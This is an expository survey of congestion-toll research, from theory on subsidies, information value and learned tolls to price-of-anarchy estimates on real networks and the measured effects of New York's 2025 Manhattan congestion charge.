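Such payments can be very effective. *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) turns tolls into payments by multiplying every full cost, latency ℓ plus toll τ, by the same λ, which changes no choices when users are alike. The new toll is λτ − (1 − λ)ℓ. With λ = 1/2, the marginal-cost toll ax on a road with latency ax + b becomes a payment of b/2 to each user, regardless of traffic.

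To compare the two, Ferguson and colleagues limit every toll or payment to a fraction β of the road's delay. If users are alike and the authority knows their sensitivity, the best subsidy is always at least as good as the best toll. For affine latency, the worst ratio with the best local toll is

4 / (3 + 2β − β²),

and the best local subsidy has the same formula with β/(1 − β) in place of β. At β = 1/4 the ratios are 1.164 for tolls and 1.125 for subsidies. Subsidies reach the optimum at β = 1/2, and tolls only at β = 1.

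When sensitivities are uncertain, the order reverses and tolls can do better than subsidies. On Pigou's roads, paying drivers to take the wide road has the same effect as an equal fixed toll on the narrow road, so uncertainty harms its performance just as much. With sensitivities from 1 to 10, the best payment is 1/11 and the ratio is 1.223. A larger payment raises the ratio because the most sensitive drivers overreact. Ferguson and colleagues proved that, under general conditions, no local subsidy can bring the ratio to 1, however much the authority spends, while large enough tolls can bring it arbitrarily close to 1.

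With affine latency, parallel roads that all carry traffic without tolls, and incentives of the form κ₁ax + κ₂b, tolls and subsidies perform equally well when the incentive limit β is 1/S_U, which is 10% of the delay in this example. At a limit of 5%, subsidies are slightly better, guaranteeing an equilibrium cost at most 1.270 times the optimum, compared with 1.273 for tolls. At 50%, tolls guarantee 1.061 and subsidies 1.223. An authority that cannot afford the subsidies could charge everyone a fixed fee to join the scheme and pay the subsidies as rebates, but the effect on route choice would be just as uncertain.

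### Which facts are worth knowing

An authority with a limited budget for research might study its roads or its drivers. In *Value of Information in Incentive Design*, Ferguson, Brown and Marden compare eight cases for two roads with affine latency and tolls of the form κax. The authority either knows the latency functions and the demand or does not, and it knows one of four things about drivers' sensitivities. The table gives the best κ and the worst ratio when sensitivities range from 1 to 10.

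| Known about sensitivities | Roads unknown | Roads known |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they are positive | no toll, 1.333 | no toll, 1.333 |
| Lowest and highest | κ = 0.226, 1.176 | κ = 0.316 or no toll, 1.090 |
| Lowest, highest and average | κ depends on the average, 1.140 | κ = 1/√(s₁s₂), 1.049 |
| The whole distribution | same κ as with the average, 1.140 | κ = 1/s*, 1 |

The value 0.226 comes from

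κ = [−S_L − S_U + √(S_L² + 14S_L·S_U + S_U²)] / (2S_L·S_U).

The value of κ is below 0.316 because the authority has to allow for a second road that nobody should use. Suppose that road takes 2.35 and the first takes x. Everybody should take the first road, for a total delay of 1. But with κ = 0.226 and a sensitivity of 10, 28% of drivers leave it to avoid the toll, and the total rises to 1.176. An authority that knew the roads would avoid this by setting no toll.

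Knowing the drivers' average sensitivity rules out some populations. If the roads are known too, the driver who is indifferent between them must have a sensitivity between s₁ and s₂, a narrower range than S_L to S_U, and the toll uses these narrower limits. If the roads are unknown, the best κ makes two worst-case pairs of roads equally bad. The same population, in which each driver's sensitivity is either S_L or S_U, is the worst one for both pairs. The authority therefore can't tell which pair it faces even if it learns the whole distribution, and the guarantee does not improve.

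With both kinds of knowledge, the authority can make the optimum an equilibrium by finding s*, the sensitivity of the driver who should be indifferent in that optimum. Suppose a quarter of the drivers on Pigou's roads have sensitivity 1 and the rest have sensitivity 10. The optimum puts half of all drivers on the narrow road, so some drivers with sensitivity 10 must be willing to use it. Therefore s* is 10 and the right toll is x/10. The hedged toll of 0.316x would keep every driver with sensitivity 10 off the narrow road, leaving it with a load of 1/4, for a ratio of 1.083.

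Knowing the roads lowers the worst-case ratio more than knowing the average sensitivity does (1.090 against 1.140), but it doesn't help without limits on sensitivity, because any toll that moves some drivers would move all of them if they were sensitive enough. These rankings are proved only for two roads. Ferguson and colleagues also simulated many random networks of five parallel roads in which the authority knew only the average and the limits, and all the ratios stayed below the two-road bound.

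### Learning from how traffic responds

An authority that does not know the latency functions can also set tolls by trial and error. In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) assume that it knows the network, the demand and the traffic pattern it wants. It can post tolls, see the resulting equilibrium loads and try again.

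The method searches for latency functions and tolls together. Each round starts with candidates for both, taken from the centre of a region that contains the true latencies and suitable tolls.

1. If the candidate latencies and tolls would not produce the target, some route that the target uses must look more expensive than an alternative. That cannot be so for the true latencies and the right tolls, which gives an inequality that the candidate violates.
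2. If they would produce the target, the authority posts the tolls. If the real traffic matches the target, the search is over.
3. Otherwise, the observed traffic must be an equilibrium for the true latencies under these tolls, but it is not one for the candidate. This again gives a violated inequality.

Each inequality cuts away at least half of the region, and the method draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around the rest. For linear latencies, it finds exact tolls after a number of trials that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For convex polynomial latencies, it gets as close to the target as the authority wants. The method may never identify the true latencies, because different latency functions can produce the same traffic. The authority can also rule out tolls on certain roads or limit what any user pays.

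Bhaskar and colleagues proved that any such method needs a number of trials at least proportional to the number of roads, even on parallel roads. In a real city, that means many experiments, each lasting until traffic settles. The authority must also choose a target traffic pattern. It might want less traffic near a hospital, but it cannot compute the pattern with the lowest total delay without knowing the latencies. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) addresses this with a method that learns a nearly optimal toll directly from observed equilibria, in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the number of resources.

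Learning which tolls to set is harder when users differ, because a small change in a toll can abruptly change which routes are cheapest for a group of users. *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) studies this case, in which the total delay has no derivative at some tolls and the authority sees only the resulting traffic. Its experiments cover 225 random networks with up to 119 roads and two to five groups of users.

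### Adjusting tolls while drivers adjust

In *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, Fujishima (2025) models an authority that sets tolls without waiting for equilibrium. The authority knows the latency functions, the size of each group r and its value of time θᵣ, perhaps from wage data. It wants to minimise delay weighted by value of time, so the harm a driver causes depends on who else is on the road, but the authority sees only the number of drivers there.

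Fujishima's rule is to act as if the mix of drivers on each route were already the optimal one. Let zᵣₖ* be the number of drivers from group r on route k at the optimum, and xₖ* the total there. When the authority observes xₖ drivers, it assumes that xₖ · zᵣₖ*/xₖ* of them belong to group r, and charges the delay they would suffer at their values of time. For separate roads whose delay equals their load, the toll is

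τₖ = xₖ · Σᵣ θᵣ zᵣₖ*/xₖ*,

the current load times the average value of time that the road's users have at the optimum. The toll changes with the load, but the average stays fixed.

In an example with two such roads and two groups of equal size, the first group's value of time is 1/2 and the second's is 3/2. At one optimum, 5/12 of all drivers use road 1, all of them from the second group, and everyone else uses road 2. The tolls are then 1.5x₁ on road 1 and 0.643x₂ on road 2.

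Fujishima assumes that drivers switch routes gradually and that, in each group, routes with below-average cost gain users. He proves that, with two groups and two separate roads with linear latency, traffic converges to the chosen optimum from any starting point where each group has some drivers on both roads.

An authority with better information can set worse tolls here. If both groups split evenly between the roads, an authority that saw the exact mix would charge 1/2 on each road, equal to the true harm. No driver would then gain by switching roads, so the weighted delay would stay at 0.5, above the optimum of 0.479. Fujishima's tolls at that split are 0.75 and 0.32, so drivers start to switch.

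Bhaskar and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the latency functions, but it assumes that all users value time equally and that traffic reaches equilibrium after every change. Fujishima's rule makes neither assumption, but the authority must know the latencies and the values of time. His convergence proof also covers a much smaller class of networks.

Travellers may lack information too. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), they learn about delays only from their own trips. In one example, route B always takes 1/2, and route A has an expected delay equal to its load. Patient travellers try A often enough to learn about it, and without tolls half of them end up using it, for a total delay of 1/2. A fixed toll of 1/4 on A reduces its load to 1/4 and the total delay to the optimum of 7/16, and the authority doesn't need to know exactly how patient the travellers are.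 But if they care too little about future trips, they never try A, and a toll on it has no effect.

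## From 2005: the gap and the effect of tolls on real roads

The worst cases in the theory use roads chosen to make selfish routing inefficient, such as one that takes no time when it is empty. For a model of a real city, researchers can compute both the equilibrium and the optimum. Most of the ratios they find between the two costs are below 1.1, and the theory can largely explain why. But these models fix who travels and when, and a toll can change both. Evidence on those changes comes mainly from cities that charge drivers, including New York since January 2025.

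### Equilibrium and optimum on city maps

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, a working paper published in a journal in 2005, computed both outcomes for seven networks. Four cover Berlin or parts of it, with demand taken from surveys of where people travel. The delay on each road follows the Bureau of Public Roads formula,

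ℓ(x) = t · (1 + α(x/c)ᵖ),

where t is the travel time on the empty road and c its practical capacity. With the usual power of p = 4, the equilibrium could in theory cost up to 2.151 times the optimum.

| Network | Road segments | Equilibrium ÷ optimum | Slowest 1% of drivers at equilibrium: travel time ÷ time on empty roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | 2,975 | 1.02 | above 1.5 |
| Chicago, simplified | 2,950 | 1.02 | above 1.6 |
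| Sioux Falls | 76 | 1.03 | above 5.1 |
| Berlin | 19,570 | 1.04 | above 2.4 |
| Three central Berlin districts | 2,184 | 1.07 | above 2.2 |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 4,040 | 1.09 | above 3.8 |
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 523 | 1.15 | above 4.4 |

The algorithm stopped once it was within 0.5% of the best value, so the smallest ratios are only approximate. Later simulations give similar numbers. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) covers Anaheim, Barcelona, Berlin, Eastern Massachusetts and Sioux Falls, where the excess cost of equilibrium ranges from 1% in Anaheim to 4% in Sioux Falls.

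Even when the optimum saves little time in total, it can make some drivers much slower than others. In Neukölln, it saves 9% of the total travel time, but 15% of drivers take over 10% longer than the quickest driver making the same journey. With marginal-cost tolls, these would be the drivers who accept a slow route to avoid a toll. Jahn and colleagues wanted a planner to recommend routes instead of charging tolls, so they ruled out any route that takes over 2% longer than the quickest one at equilibrium travel times. This kept two thirds of the saving, and only 4.5% of drivers took over 10% longer than the quickest driver making the same journey.

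### Why the ratios are small

The simplest explanation is the one that Correa and colleagues gave: most trips take a good while even on empty roads. Their bound of 1/(1 − (1 − η)β), with β = 0.535 for degree 4, assumes that on every road at least a share η of the equilibrium travel time would remain without traffic. The proof also works if only the network's total travel time has that share, because

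Σₑ (ℓₑ(xₑ) − ℓₑ(yₑ))yₑ ≤ β · Σₑ (ℓₑ(xₑ) − ℓₑ(0))xₑ ≤ β(1 − η) · SC(x).

The first step applies the definition of β to the part of each delay that depends on traffic, and the second uses only the total share, so a single number for a whole city is enough. Transport agencies publish one, the travel time index, which is the time a trip takes in congestion divided by the time it takes on empty roads. In the 2005 figures that Correa and colleagues cite, Los Angeles had the highest index in the United States, 1.75, and the average for very large urban areas was 1.48. Setting η to 1/1.75 for Los Angeles gives a bound of 1.30, and setting it to 1/1.48 for the average very large urban area gives 1.21.

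This does not explain the low ratio in Sioux Falls, where some drivers take more than five times as long as they would on empty roads. If the average driver there took four times as long, the bound would still allow a ratio of 1.67, but the simulated ratio is 1.03. Heavy congestion can itself keep the ratio low. In *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the ratio for Sioux Falls is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises above 1 as traffic grows, and then falls steadily back towards 1. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites earlier work on Boston, London and New York that found the same pattern, except that the ratio rises and falls several times in the middle range. Wang and colleagues' result on affine latency suggests why it does so, since the ratio peaks where some route is about to come into use or drop out.

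In very light traffic, delays are almost constant, so drivers barely affect one another and each driver's quickest route is also best for everyone. In very heavy traffic, the fixed part of each delay becomes negligible. If all delays then grow like the same power of the load, the equilibrium is nearly optimal, as on the earlier pair of roads with delays x and 2x.

If the powers differ, the ratio still tends to 1. Take two parallel roads with delays x and x².

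- With 2 units of traffic, one unit takes each road and the total delay is 2. The optimum moves 0.13 units to the first road and costs 1.935, so the ratio is 1.033.
- With 110 units, 100 take the first road and 10 the second, and everybody has a delay of 100. The optimum moves fewer than 2 units, and the ratio is 1.008.

*When is selfish routing bad?* proves that the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic for a large class of latency functions, including all polynomials. The paper also constructs a network with three roads whose delays follow a pattern that repeats as traffic grows, so the ratio keeps oscillating between two values above 1. Real roads are unlikely to behave like this, but the example shows that the result does not extend to all latency functions.

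Correa and colleagues also conclude that inefficiency should be largest at intermediate levels of congestion. On nearly empty roads, drivers take the routes a planner would choose, and on jammed roads the main problem is a lack of capacity, which better routing can't fix.

### Estimates from recorded traffic

The simulations assume that drivers are in equilibrium and that the delay formulas are right. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, relaxed the second assumption for the roads of Eastern Massachusetts. They used traffic data to estimate drivers' route preferences and how many people travel between each pair of places, then computed the ratio from the fitted model.

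*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) also avoids the equilibrium assumption. It uses the recorded trips of students in Singapore and divides their total travel time by the total time of the best directions for the same trips. The study can't observe travel times at the social optimum, so it brackets the ratio using two sets of directions. For students who travelled by private transport, the ratio is 1.94 with the best directions for light traffic and 1.40 with those for heavy traffic.

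These numbers are higher than any in the simulations, but they measure something broader. The upper figure counts all delay caused by traffic as waste, though even perfect coordination could not remove most of it. Both figures also include time that students lost by not taking the quickest route, which is unrelated to the externality. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) still treats the Singapore result as evidence that real networks are close to efficient, and notes that if the ratio were 2, coordination alone could double the average commuter's speed.

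None of these estimates accounts for drivers' choice of departure time. In the bottleneck model, the equilibrium cost is twice the optimal cost even on a single road, where drivers have no choice of route. The ratio of 1.03 for Sioux Falls therefore limits only the savings from better routing at a given level of traffic. A toll could save more by persuading people to travel earlier, later, by train or not at all.

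### New York's charge

Since 5 January 2025, a car that enters Manhattan at or below 60th Street pays $9 a day between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends. At other times it pays $2.25. The highways along the two rivers are free. Before the charge began, 90% of economists in a survey expected it to cut congestion substantially inside the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic would rise on the roads just outside it.

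Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, measured speeds with Google Maps data. Traffic usually moves faster in January and February than in the autumn, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. They instead compared New York with a synthetic control, a combination of Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore that predicts what New York's speeds would have been without the toll.

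The first version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* reported that weekday peak speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour within two months. By comparison with the other cities, it estimated that the toll raised speeds by 15%. Later versions estimate a gain of 11% and find little effect on air quality, spending in shops and restaurants, or the number of visitors to the area.

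Speeds also rose outside the zone. Cook and colleagues sorted roads by the share of their traffic that had been heading into the zone before the toll. In the first version, speeds rose by 16% on roads where that share was above 80%, and by 4% where it was below 20%. Speeds on roads in the Bronx, however, were about 2.5% lower. Most of the free roads led to the zone, so fewer trips into it meant less traffic on them too. When free roads instead compete with a tolled one, drivers avoiding the toll often congest them.

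These small gains outside the zone make up most of the benefit. The table uses figures from draft slides by Cook and colleagues for an average day, with travel time valued at $40 an hour.

| | Private cars entering the zone | Private cars elsewhere | Charged taxi and ride-hailing trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 274,000 | 27.3 million | 319,000 |
| Hours saved | 12,780 | 89,930 | 10,300 |
| Time saved per trip | 2.8 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
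| Average charge | $7.90 | none | about $1 |
| Total gain to users | −$1.7 million | +$3.6 million | +$0.1 million |

On Pigou's roads, a toll leaves every driver as well off as before until the authority refunds the revenue, but in New York the people who pay are worse off on average. In a revised version of their paper, Cook and colleagues calculate that a car driver heading for the zone gains only if they value an hour at more than $153. Drivers as a group gain at least $14.3 million a week, before counting the revenue, which goes to public transport. This result depends on adding up savings of a few seconds and valuing them at the same hourly rate as longer ones. If drivers do not notice a saving of 12 seconds, the group's gain disappears and the case for the toll depends on the revenue and what it buys.

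### How much traffic disappeared

Estimates of the fall in traffic vary more than estimates of the change in speed. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll, puts the fall at 15% (Nessen 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*). *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues 2026) compares areas on either side of the 60th Street boundary and finds about 21% less passenger traffic and ambulances reaching patients 5–6% faster. It finds little sign that traffic moved to neighbouring areas. Comparing the two sides of the boundary helped separate the effect of the toll from that of a new rule, introduced at about the same time, that ambulances must take patients to the nearest hospital.

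*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) gives a much larger figure, a 42% fall in hourly traffic on streets inside the zone relative to Manhattan streets north of it. There are reasons to doubt this estimate. The toll also affects the comparison streets, so any traffic that moved there would exaggerate the fall. The separate estimates for peak and off-peak hours, 38% and 27%, are both lower than the overall estimate, although an average should lie between them. Prajapati also finds 25% more traffic on the East River bridges and interprets this as a sign that drivers switched routes. But the paper notes that the bridges from Brooklyn lead into the zone, so drivers would have little reason to use them to avoid the toll.

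A 15% fall in traffic can produce an 11% rise in speed because the effect of traffic on speed depends on how close a road is to capacity. In the first months of the toll, the number of cars fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel. Traffic on the bridge, unlike in the tunnel, had been at a level where one car more or less makes a large difference to speed.

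There is also a limit to how much faster traffic on the central streets can get. The average speed there is below 15 miles per hour at 3 a.m., and it was 8.2 in the daytime before the toll. If the night-time speed is close to that of empty streets, at least 55% of the daytime travel time is not caused by congestion. With a fixed number of trips and delays of degree 4, the bound of Correa and colleagues then limits the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost for these streets to 1.32.

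### Other cities and a randomised trial

Cities that introduced such charges earlier had similar results. Traffic in Stockholm fell by roughly 20% during a trial in 2006, and the reduction lasted after the charge became permanent. London and Milan also recorded less traffic in the charged area. Traffic also fell on the free roads leading into central London, but in Milan it rose on some free roads that drivers could use instead. Public opinion can change quickly. Support in Stockholm rose from 36% before the launch to 66% a year later. In New York, 29% of residents were in favour in December 2024.

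Each of these studies compares a whole city with something else, so its result depends on how well the comparison represents the city without a charge. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning charges to drivers at random. Kreindler ran one in Bangalore and used it to estimate the behavioural parameters of a model of peak-hour pricing. Such a trial can measure how individuals respond to a price. But if it charges only a small share of a city's drivers, it hardly changes congestion for everyone else, so the effect of charging the whole city still has to be estimated with the model.

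### What a cordon charges for

Marginal-cost tolls differ from road to road and from moment to moment, but New York charges one price for entering an area. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* explains that drivers who cross the same boundary therefore pay the same even if they cause very different amounts of delay, and that some of the congestion can move to nearby roads, which have no toll. Charging for each road would require a dense network of sensors or satellite tracking of every car. The sensors are usually too expensive, and tracking proposals often fail because of privacy concerns.

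The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel show the first problem. Removing one car saves other drivers much more time on the bridge than in the tunnel, so the marginal-cost toll would be higher on the bridge. The second problem is less clear-cut, because most of the spillovers that Cook and colleagues measured are on free roads that feed the zone, not on roads that compete with it. Under Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's rule, spillovers on feeder roads are a reason for a higher toll.

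New York's price also changes only at fixed hours. In the bottleneck model, such steps leave part of the queue in place and make drivers hurry to get through before the price rises. Pandit (2025), in *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing*, used data on visits to businesses to look for shifts in the timing of trips around the hours when the price changes. The study found a shift of 5.75% at 5 a.m. on weekdays and none at the other changes, including those at weekends. The price is constant for most of the day, so it gives drivers no reason to move a trip from 8 a.m. to 10 a.m.

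Vehicles that cause the same delay also pay different amounts. A private car pays $9 once a day, however far it drives inside the zone, whereas a taxi trip costs 75 cents extra and a ride-hailing trip $1.50. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this is unfair and makes the charge less effective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. In the table above, private drivers pay almost eight times as much per trip as taxi passengers but save only about one and a half times as much time.

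Politics determined the size of New York's toll more than a calculation of delay did. The governor cut the planned toll from $15 to $9 before the launch. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* accepts the lower price as politically realistic but suggests that $15 may have been closer to the best level for traffic. The toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031, which would let researchers compare traffic at three prices. The data so far cover only one price, which is not enough to show how close the toll is to the optimum.

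As of November 2026, New York's congestion toll has survived every legal challenge. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration could not revoke federal approval of the toll, and in June the US Department of Transportation appealed. Its lawyers argue that an agency can always reconsider and withdraw such an approval (Colon 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). A month after the appeal began, a federal appeals court refused two suburban counties' request to pause the toll (Uebelacker 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The toll raised $500 million in 2025. On 18 November the Federal Highway Administration, part of the same department, offered other large cities $100 million in grants for measures against congestion, including charges for entering a central zone.
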